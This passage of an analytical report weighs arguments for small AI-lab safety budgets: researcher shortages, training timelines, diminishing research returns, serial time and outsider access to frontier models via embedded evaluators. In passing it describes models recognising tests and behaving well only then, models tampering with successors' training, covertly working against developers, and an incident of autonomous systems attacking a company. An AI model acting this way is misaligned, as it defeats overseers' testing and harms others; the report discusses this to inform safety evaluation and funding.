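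Barnes is in a good position to know, and she was describing actual high-paying vacancies at one employer. If half a million dollars doesn't fill a job, an absolute shortage of qualified researchers starts to look plausible.

But METR is at a disadvantage in hiring. It advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but base salary is only part of what a lab pays. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its pay is close to the companies' but comes without stock. Anthropic has filed to go public this year, and the stock may be worth more than the salary. METR also takes no money from frontier labs or their employees, to protect its independence, though it does accept free computing power. So at least part of METR's hiring problem is insufficient pay, and the labs' own pay packages help to cause it.

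Painter also thought more lab employees might join METR once governments had set up clear rules for outside auditing. He expected that the field could then grow very quickly, which is possible only if the people already exist.

METR does not seem to have tested how much higher pay would help it hire. A METR job advert online by May 2024 gave a range of $209,000 to $555,000, and the top figure in August 2026 was slightly lower. The comparison is rough because the two figures may be for different jobs, but an employer competing hard for scarce researchers would normally have raised its offer over two years in which AI salaries rose sharply.

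METR's reports to its supporters are more positive about hiring than the press coverage. METR's winter *Progress Report* (2026) described the organisation as "investing heavily in hiring". Its March to June *Progress Report* (2026) credited "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for a series of hires, including researchers from top doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Both accounts can be true, because METR can hire good people steadily and still be far short of the number Barnes wants. However, reports to donors tend to stress success, and an interview about unfilled jobs also advertises them.

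In the same interview, Barnes said a rational society would put a larger share of its AI investment into governance, safety testing and research on risks. She evidently thinks both that the world should spend more and that money can't quickly enlarge METR. Those views are consistent if the spending produces more qualified researchers.

### A government team that pays less

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is evidence that METR's difficulty is not universal. Its technical staff of more than 100 is roughly three times METR's whole staff and includes senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute hired them while paying less than the private sector.

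The AI Security Institute's statement that "we need top talent" is no evidence of a shortage, because nearly every employer says that. Its vacancies are more informative. A version of its careers page from around March 2026 listed no open technical roles. By about October, its *Current openings* page had eight entries. At least four only invited people to express interest, and three of the others were for a senior engineer, an engineering lead and the lead of a research team. A short list could mean that the institute had filled its posts, or that the government had not approved more. Still, it doesn't look like an organisation with a large budget and dozens of unfilled posts, and the specific jobs it advertised were mostly senior, as Teichman's interviews would lead us to expect.

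The institute may have recruited so many people for less money partly because the pay gap is smaller than civil service salaries suggest, since it adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. The rest of the explanation is probably what it offers besides pay. In its *Misuse Red Team* job advert, the AI Security Institute promises direct lines to the prime minister's office and calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind. Someone who cares about AI risk may accept a lower salary for influence, colleagues and early access to models. Supply elasticity leaves out these benefits because it tracks only pay. A lab or donor can make safety jobs more attractive by spending on working conditions, and the money may go further there than on higher salaries, which existing staff would have to receive too.

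The institute's own rules also shrink its pool of candidates. Some roles need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. These requirements can leave a job unfilled even when qualified people in other countries would take it.

Competition for these people will probably grow. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, and American lawmakers want independent auditors to check the labs. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a yearly audit of each company and an outside assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. She reports that too few people have the skills to do this and that training them may take longer than many expect. Nat Purser, who works on audit standards at the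 nonprofit AVERI, told her the shortage could be overcome, but only with a concerted effort. A congresswoman drafting a federal bill plans a transition period in which the government does some of the auditing while the profession grows. Purser and the federal bill's drafters treat the shortage as a training lag that they expect deliberate effort to shorten.

### How long it takes to make a supervisor

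One reply to the talent argument is that money can pay for training. A great deal of training is already under way. Kairos and Constellation count more than 20 research fellowships, most launched in the past few years, and expect them to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They put the existing field at a few thousand researchers, so that year's fellows would come close to matching it in number.

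The real number of new people is lower. Beginners often attend several programmes in turn, so the same person may be counted more than once. Kairos and Constellation describe a typical path with four programmes before the first junior job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same range of 2,000 to 2,500, but the figure probably comes from the same source. It also notes that the last good estimate of the field's size dates from 2023. Some fellows also leave the field. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and the rate is probably lower at most other programmes because MATS is so prestigious.

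Money does not seem to limit the number of places. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to then-unpublished research by the review's writer, yet many leave places empty. One explanation is that too few applicants are good enough. The writer suspects that the programmes also turn away many promising people, because a small team has to judge thousands of applications in very little time. If so, money would help by paying for more reviewers and longer trials. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let an organisation look at four or five times as many candidates, although the candidates would produce less research.

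More fellows would not soon solve the shortage of supervisors. Most fellowships for people entering the field last months, and Teichman's interviewees said three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only with close guidance. A fellow then needs a job and some years of supervised work. Nobody has published a measured figure, but a fair guess is that someone without previous research experience needs three to five years from the start of a fellowship to begin supervising others. On that guess, the fellows of 2026 would be running teams between 2029 and 2031. People with doctorates might need one or two years, because they have already done supervised research elsewhere. A senior machine learning researcher who changes field might need only months to learn the new problems.

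On the 6-to-12-month timeline that worried Amodei, only moving experienced people into safety work could help in time. If the danger is five or ten years away, training beginners would also work.

Supervisors also train future supervisors, which makes early money worth more. Suppose each supervisor trains three people at a time, training takes four years, and one trainee in three becomes able to supervise. The number of supervisors then doubles every four years, so a field that started four years earlier would have twice as many today. If funding for extra help let each supervisor take on four trainees instead of three, the number of supervisors would grow about 5.4 times in eight years instead of 4 times. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much worse, but growth compounds in any process where graduates become teachers.

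Paying senior researchers to supervise juniors takes time away from their own research, which may be worth more than the supervision if the danger is close. Some supervision may also become less useful as AI systems take over the work that juniors now do.

### Managers and operations staff

The shortage extends beyond researchers. Kairos and Constellation say the hardest jobs to fill are for programme managers, founders, chiefs of staff and other generalists. They say that often no more than five of the hundreds who apply for such a job meet the basic requirements. They count about seven fellowships for this kind of work, with around 300 places in 2026. They had a reason to stress the gap, because they had just launched a programme to train generalists, but they say their view draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders in the field.

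They run training programmes for a living, and they think the field now gets smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top tenth. This is one of the better arguments for small budgets. However, they want more spending on generalists, and they believe motivated juniors can learn that work fairly quickly.

Research managers matter most for the supervision problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes them as especially hard to find and adds that a good one need not be a great researcher. If a manager can take over planning, hiring and weekly check-ins, the senior scientist can focus on the mentoring that only a scientist can do, and can probably supervise more people. Similarly, a good head of operations can let a small organisation hire several more researchers. Grantmakers are also scarce, which delays funding to employers.

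A shortage of managers and support staff is a much weaker excuse for low safety spending at frontier labs than at small nonprofits. Finance, legal and personnel jobs rarely require much knowledge of AI safety, particularly in a large organisation, and a company with thousands of employees already has experienced managers.

### Could the labs have paid for this earlier?

If the shortage is mostly a training lag, lab leaders should be asked what their labs did about it three to five years ago. The shortage was publicly known. In May 2024, MATS published an earlier report on what safety teams needed, and a 2023 survey had already found that the field lacked information security experts. A lab that had paid for a few hundred extra training places in 2022 or 2023, and for the people to supervise them, would be getting its first new team leads about now.

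The public record suggests that funders other than the labs paid for much of the training. In its 2025 study, MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from three charitable funders, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and it lists no lab among them. This is evidence about only one programme's funding, and labs do train people in other ways, such as through Anthropic's own safety fellowship.

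One decent excuse is that the kind of person in demand has changed. MATS said, when asked how its 2024 report had held up, that organisations used to want mainly people who could quickly run experiments someone else had planned, and that researchers who can start new lines of work have since become more sought after. A lab that planned its training in 2023 might therefore have trained the wrong mix of people. Another excuse is that the models of 2023 may have been poor material to learn on, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies. But learning to design experiments and manage a team would still have been useful later.

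A more commercial reason is that training is a bad investment for any one company, because the trainee can take the benefit to a rival. Economists would expect firms to train too few people for this reason. But it is an odd reason for someone who puts the odds of catastrophe at one in four. A safety researcher who moves to a competitor still works on the problem, and a person who mainly feared catastrophe would be glad of that. They could more reasonably fear that trainees would move into capability research and make the problem worse. The 80 percent figure from MATS is consistent with some trainees doing so, but it is not evidence that most do.

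A lab that missed the chance to train people in 2023 can still find senior safety staff fastest on its own capability teams. Many people there can run large experiments and lead other researchers, and Teichman's interviews show that labs already use their own engineers to implement safety work. Not all of them would be good at safety research or willing to do it. The lab could move those who are without finding anyone new, though this would slow its progress on capabilities somewhat.

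## Are ideas and time the limit?

Training more supervisors helps only if there is useful research for them to supervise. A defender of small safety budgets can doubt that such research exists. On this view, alignment lacks the right ideas, so more people, however able, would add little by working on the current ones.

Extra researchers could be that unproductive for any of three reasons. They may duplicate each other's work, face harder problems as the field uses up its easy ideas, or have to wait for someone else to finish an earlier step. All three look like slow progress from outside, but they have different consequences for a budget.

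### Duplicated effort

When two teams run the same experiment, the second result adds little beyond confirmation. The economist who later modelled AI risk spending, Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, allowed for this waste by making research output grow with the number of researchers raised to a power below one. In its simplest form,

output = c · N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers, c is a constant for how productive they are, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra people add. Doubling output takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, a field of 100 researchers that produces 10 useful results a year would need 400 to produce 20.

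In this formula, the next researcher adds λ times as much as the average one. With 100 people and λ = 0.5, the average person accounts for 0.1 of a result a year and a newcomer adds about 0.05, which is still half the average despite a lot of duplication. Extra hiring would be nearly worthless only if λ were close to zero. At 0.1, for example, four times as many people would produce only 15 percent more.

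Under this formula, a newcomer also adds more to a small field than to a large one. With λ at 0.5, a newcomer to a field of 100 adds ten times as much as a newcomer to a field of 10,000. AI safety has perhaps a few thousand researchers, which suggests that it is far from saturated. But crowding depends on how many different projects are worth doing, so headcount can be misleading. Two hundred people might already be too many if there were only five promising ideas in alignment.

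### Ideas that get harder to find

Even if researchers never duplicate each other's work, they may find less each year because earlier researchers made the easy discoveries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures this using research productivity, which is the growth rate of some output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of people working to improve it.

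Research productivity fell in almost every area studied. Chip density has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a fall in productivity of about 6.8 percent a year. Productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for progress against cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 percent of the firms sampled. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort has risen by a factor of 23.

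These figures show that research money buys less than it used to, but they only weakly support a small safety budget. A decline of 6.8 percent a year takes about ten years to halve productivity, so it cannot explain why the next dollar would achieve almost nothing this year. Chip companies badly needed the next result, so they responded to harder problems by spending more and continuing to hire, which kept chip density doubling.

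Alignment may also be at an earlier stage of diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors because research effort there grew so much. A young field with few researchers should have more easy ideas left, and Amodei's "gold mine" remark implies that better models have made some of them easier. But a safety programme that grew tenfold in a year might use up its easy ideas much faster than the chip industry did. Alignment may also never have had easy ideas, at least for the part of the problem that concerns AI more capable than people.

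### When success needs one breakthrough

Suppose alignment needs a single breakthrough, and each serious research programme has a 5 percent chance of making it. Most programmes would then achieve nothing. A graph of progress against spending would stay flat until the breakthrough and then jump, and anyone looking at the flat part would conclude that spending more doesn't help.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that no present approach can solve the problem, and that otherwise each programme has a 5 percent chance of solving it. The first programme then has a 2.5 percent chance of success. After ten failures in a row, the next programme's chance falls to about 1.9 percent, and after fifty, to about 0.4 percent. Fifty failures are a serious warning, but ten should reduce the funder's hopes by only a quarter. The numbers are invented, but whenever success is rare, a short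 record of failure is weak evidence about what a much larger effort would achieve.

Returns can also form a step because some projects, such as building a telescope, achieve nothing below a minimum size. Suppose a $5 billion safety project would cut the odds of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, but a $1 billion version would achieve nothing. A lab spending $100 million would see no benefit from spending one more dollar. Yet if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the full project would return ten dollars for every dollar spent. In such a case, premise 1's focus on the next dollar gives the wrong answer, and the lab has to compare whole projects. But someone has to propose the project first, and it is hard to blame a lab leader for not funding one that no researcher has described.

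### Funding many approaches at once

When nobody knows which idea is right, one response is to back several. Christiano (2026) makes this argument in *Returning to ARC*, where he explains why he has gone back to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. ARC is looking for ways to explain step by step why a neural network behaves as it does. It hopes to use these explanations to predict when the network will misbehave, and then to train it not to.

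Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes superhuman in all areas at 20 to 30 percent. He says most current research tries to influence what models learn from training, stop them from acting maliciously, or detect misalignment. He expects many of these methods to work or fail together, because they depend on similar assumptions.

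That correlation can greatly reduce what a funder gains from backing more projects. Ten independent projects, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. If all ten depended on the same assumption, that chance could stay close to 10 percent. So a lab that triples its budget may gain much more by funding unrelated ideas than by tripling its existing teams.

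Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce risk by a couple of percent of its starting level, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If we again assume a loss of $1 trillion, that reduction would be worth $4 billion, and ARC lists only five full-time researchers. Christiano was recruiting for ARC when he wrote this, so his estimate deserves some scepticism. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the work would still be worth $40 million. The estimate covers the whole project, though, and an extra dollar given to ARC might do much less than the average dollar.

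Some funders already support several approaches at once. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lists 15 small projects that explore different mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI. Each can receive up to £500,000, so together they cost at most £7.5 million. Funding several such sets of projects would be a very small expense for a frontier lab.

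More money could not easily buy more good ideas. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of research funding thought that only a few dozen people could seriously judge an ambitious proposal, and that these people tend to prefer their own directions. If so, funders would run short of ideas and judges quite early. This is a better argument for small budgets than the claim that present work is useless, because it explains why even a worried and generous funder might struggle to spend more.

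### Braun and Shlegeris on ambitious research

The same discussion shows that a shortage of ideas is hard to distinguish from a shortage of support for them. It began in 2026 when Dan Braun, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that he wished the typical safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems. He said job and funding incentives discourage this, and he wanted to thank the people who had taken that risk anyway, including those whose work led nowhere.

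Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research and sits on ARC's board, was not persuaded. He was glad that people had tried ARC's approach, but he could not think of ambitious directions that he wanted the field to reward more strongly. He thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network works internally, had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. He agreed that jobs at AI companies push researchers towards whatever problems seem important at the moment, but not that funders do the same.

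Braun replied that he and Shlegeris probably disagreed about how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work. Braun rated deep learning theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, among the promising directions, while Shlegeris was not excited about encouraging more people to enter either. Their main disagreement seems to be whether the neglected ideas are good. If they are, poor incentives are holding back progress and money could help, but if not, the incentives are working and funding more such work would be a waste.

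A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said they could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year to researchers using mathematical methods to seek stronger guarantees of safety. The organisation wanted to spend more on such work. This makes it hard to argue that funders refuse ambitious research, though the grantmaker didn't think the figure settled the matter.

It also leaves part of Braun's complaint unanswered. He accepted that the directions he admired had some funding, but he was concerned about how much income people give up to pursue them. He guessed that one independent researcher, Steven Byrnes, could earn at least ten times as much by joining a lab to do less ambitious safety work. If Braun is right, the labs contribute to the shortage of new ideas by paying the people who might have them to work on something else. A lab leader could change that by funding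 more speculative work at lab salaries, which is a reason to raise a safety budget.

Neither man argued that safety research as a whole has run out of useful work. Shlegeris wished that interpretability researchers had been more pragmatic earlier, so he objected to where the effort went. Christiano chose a speculative project for himself, but he thinks developers could push existing methods much harder and significantly reduce the chance of an AI takeover. In a reply to a reader, he said it was fairly likely that AI would take over because developers had badly implemented existing methods that could have worked in principle. In that case the field would have enough ideas but too little careful work, and more staff could do that work.

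The reader argued that most of what people call alignment technique is ordinary training with rewards, and saw little progress on anything that might control a much more capable system. The two of them disagreed about whether the field's present ideas had much further to go.

### Steps that have to wait

Some research takes a long time however many people work on it, because one step needs the result of another. The calendar time this requires is called serial time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, illustrates it with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*.

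Suppose alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years earlier, the research will be unfinished, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work are done.

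Soares was arguing against people who justify capability research by the alignment progress that comes with it, but the model also applies to budgets. Doubling the staff would finish the parallel work sooner, but the 25-year pieces would still take 25 years. He thinks that observing how current models behave is mostly parallel, since many people can do it at once, while developing new concepts is mostly serial. He compares the serial work to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where somebody had to think for years before others could contribute.

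Soares has also argued that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Each new person with a vision tends to start a new research direction, and assistants can perhaps double the speed of an existing one. If every direction would take exactly 30 years to succeed, starting more of them would save no time.

But research directions surely differ in how long they take, as Soares accepts, so starting more of them does help. Suppose each takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely. One direction takes 30 years on average. With four under way, the quickest takes 18 years on average. With nine it takes 14, and with 39 it takes 11. So money can save a lot of time at first, but no amount of it can reduce the wait below ten years. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the danger arrives.

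There is little evidence that alignment research is so serial. General relativity and algebraic geometry are memorable because they were unusual, and large teams working in parallel have produced plenty of useful science. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, usually in several rounds. Yet he thinks a lack of people and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. He adds that this difficulty can shrink. A good simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and a lab can pay for tools like that.

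### No measurement of the returns

The points above would matter less if someone had measured what extra safety research achieves, but no published study appears to have done so. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, states that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Counting papers would not measure this, since a hundred papers on a method that later fails may not reduce the risk at all.

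Trammell says that how well research can run in parallel has "barely been studied" even for AI research in general. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. A similar test with a safety task, such as finding faults deliberately planted in a model, would at least give an estimate of λ for that task, but it would provide little evidence about work that needs a new concept.

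Without data, modellers have to assume how quickly returns diminish. In Gan's model, half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises with the square root of the share of compute that a lab gives to safety. Raising that share from 5 percent to 100 percent, a twentyfold increase, makes safety knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

In his main scenario, safety knowledge has to cut the danger from the final, most capable model by a factor of about 57 to bring it below a fixed ceiling. That would take about 47 months if safety research got its usual 5 percent of the lab's compute. With all of the compute it would still take at least 17 months, or 34 if safety research were half as productive as he assumes. In the model, then, extra compute can save at most about 30 months. The 17-month minimum isn't quite serial time in Soares's sense, because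 it exists only because a lab cannot give safety more than all of its compute. The inputs are also one forecasting group's judgements.

### Time as the scarce resource

If steps must be done in sequence, calendar time becomes more valuable than money. Suppose a solution needs three steps of two years each and seven years remain. A funder who starts now has a year to spare. One who starts in eighteen months will finish six months too late, even with ten times the money.

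The belief that safety research has to be done in sequence can therefore justify a small budget, but not a delay in starting. The first step may need only a few people, and hiring a thousand more would not speed it up. But those few should already be working, with secure funding, on whatever is likely to take longest. A lab leader who uses this belief to explain low spending should be able to identify those people.

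Such a leader should also value extra months very highly, and slowing development is one way to gain them. A commenter on Soares's post considered the time between when people roughly understand how to build general AI and when that AI becomes strongly superintelligent, and guessed that each doubling of it could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the whole future. But a doubling is worth much more to research that was about to finish than to research with decades to go. Christiano expects that even a successful effort to gain time would add months or years rather than decades. Research that needs five years would have to begin before anyone knew whether the extra time was coming.

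## Does useful safety research need the strongest models?

Even if some safety research has to start early, a lab leader might say that most of it should wait for better models to study. One claim, about timing, is that some failures appear only in very capable models, so money spent before those models exist buys less. People also make a claim about access, which is that a few companies control the strongest models, so a grant to an outside researcher achieves less than the same money would inside a lab.

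Either claim can explain why a researcher has nothing suitable to study, but the remedies differ. A lab can get strong models sooner only by speeding up capability research, which also brings the danger closer, but it can give outsiders access to the models it already has whenever it chooses.

### Anthropic's case for research at the frontier

The main published statement of the timing claim is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A major reason the company exists, it wrote, is its belief that safety researchers need to work on "frontier" systems. It gave four reasons:

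- The most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written set of principles. Another is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question for a judge.
- Researchers need to know how methods change as models grow, because the models that worry them are future ones.
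- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can provide convincing evidence of it.

The first reason has held up fairly well. Safety testers now worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers can learn little about handling this ability from a model too weak to have it.

The third reason partly counts against waiting, since seeing a trend also requires results from smaller models. A team that starts late could go back and test old models, but that would use up some of its remaining time. Early methods can also lead to later ones. Anthropic wrote that Constitutional AI and its work on debate would not have been possible without earlier research on training models from human feedback.

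In the same document, Anthropic called safety research urgently important and asked public and private bodies to support it, so it was not arguing for a small budget. Its four reasons are a case for letting a safety-minded company build frontier models, though it admitted that such a company might speed up dangerous technology. Building strong models to study them makes sense if problems show up gradually, but it is reckless if they appear suddenly in a model that nobody can control. A lab that takes that risk for the sake of research should do a lot of research. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure for one week, when about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, though the figure leaves out staff.

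### When waiting pays

Suppose the danger arrives in 30 months. Only weak models exist for the first 24 months, and strong ones are available for the last six. Each researcher produces one useful result a month with weak models and three with strong ones. A lab has budgeted for 2,400 researcher-months of work.

The table compares four ways to spend it. The last column allows for duplicated effort by using the formula from the previous section with λ = 0.5, so four times as many people produce only twice as much. Both columns assume that a team of 100 produces 100 results a month with weak models.

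| Plan | Results without duplication | Results with duplication |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers work for the first 24 months | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 400 researchers start when strong models arrive, ready at once | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| The same 400 need three months to settle in | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 25 people prepare for 24 months, then 300 researchers start, ready at once | 5,400 | about 3,100 |

Waiting is clearly best if 400 capable people can start work on the day the strong models arrive. But three months of settling in halves their output, and duplicated work reduces it further, to less than that of the team that started at the beginning. If the lab can find and supervise only 100 people, the final six months yield at most 1,800 results, and some of those will come too late to build into a model.

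In the last plan, 25 people spend two years building tools and preparing engineers from other teams to switch to safety work. They produce no results of their own, but in both columns the plan does better than waiting without preparation. That would be true even if researchers learned as little from weak models as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests.

A lab also can't be sure of getting six months with strong models before the danger arrives. With no settling in and no duplication, waiting is better on average only if the chance of getting those months is above one in three. With duplication, the chance has to be above two in three.

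The example also overstates the tradeoff for a rich company. A charity with a fixed fund may have to choose between hiring researchers now and hiring them later. But if a researcher costs $1 million a year in pay and other expenses, 100 of them would cost $200 million over two years, or about 0.15 percent of the cash Anthropic had on hand. The company could pay for them and still have plenty left to hire more later, so it only has to decide whether the early work is worth its cost. That work can be well worth funding even if it is a third as productive as later work.

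Next year's models will nearly always be better to study than this year's, so a lab could use the timing claim to put off spending every year, even though Amodei now considers current models a "gold mine".

### Why access matters to outsiders

Outside researchers do face an access limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it.

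Apollo argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, and an outsider would have needed OpenAI's permission to find it, however large their grant.

Labs have given such permission before. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has let selected outside researchers study Claude since 2022, starting before Claude was on sale. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through development) since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, along with the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies decided which private information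 METR could publish.

None of this limits a lab's own safety staff. A lab leader who says grants to outsiders are small because outsiders lack access to the strongest models is describing a result of the lab's own policy.

### What access costs a lab

The main drawbacks of opening up to outsiders are less secrecy, weaker security and lost staff time. Secrecy matters partly for commercial reasons, but it can also matter for safety. A leader who fears a race to build dangerous AI has good reason not to leak training methods that would help rivals go faster.

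The security worry is also reasonable. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a lab would want stronger protection before it let copies of an unreleased model leave its premises. The lab can avoid much of this risk by having evaluators work on site, using its equipment.

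Staff time is the easiest cost for a rich company to bear, because it can hire people to help answer questions, set up accounts and check reports for secrets. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. This is only a plan, and it does not show how much the money will improve safety, but it does show that a lab can find a way to spend far more on outside scrutiny than most safety nonprofits could raise.

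### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a METR team such access. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

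Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto their conclusions.

Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a published study. Between August and October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR could share its main conclusions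 about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. That may be enough for a regulator who wants a trustworthy verdict, but researchers need the evidence to build on the work.

OpenAI named four outside assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the company's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It also draws on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

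| Assessor | What it will study | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers placed inside the company, analysing model internals |
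| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw written reasoning |

OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the public will learn. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also cause delays. Its September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors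 should test*), and the November programme has disclosure periods.

Transluce describes its terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and an unredacted version of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to study. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

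Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes are narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

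Two competing labs announced different access terms within five weeks of each other, so trade secrets and security don't require every lab to offer the same level of access. Each lab has some freedom to offer more.

The new access will help evaluation more than research on new safety methods, because most of these teams will check how models and safeguards behave. Goodfire comes closest to developing methods, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Academics with new alignment ideas still can't test them on unreleased models, so limited access remains a fair reason for donors to expect less from some grants.

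Grants can still prepare outside groups for when a lab gives them access. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors could not buy access to Anthropic or OpenAI, but they funded an organisation that could send teams when the companies offered it. METR now needs people for both labs, so difficulty hiring may soon limit this work more than lack of access does.

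### Research that needs no permission

Some companies let anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers with a copy can record what happens inside the network as it answers a question, change part of it and see how the answer changes. They can retrain the model to see which kinds of training produce bad behaviour. They can also plant a hidden fault and check whether another team's method finds it. All of this is useful safety research, and ordinary customers of a closed model can't do most of it.

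Researchers cannot learn from open weights how a lab uses its models internally, and companies that publish weights often keep the training data and earlier checkpoints private. Running the largest open models also takes a lot of compute. But open models are not very far behind the leading ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek was assessing its own product, and the gap to unreleased models is probably larger.

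How much the delay matters depends on how long strong models exist before the danger arrives. In the example with six months of strong models, outsiders who were six months behind would miss the whole period. If the period lasted three years, they would miss a sixth of it and could spend the rest studying models with similar abilities, without needing a lab's permission.

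## Is computing power a limit that money can lift?

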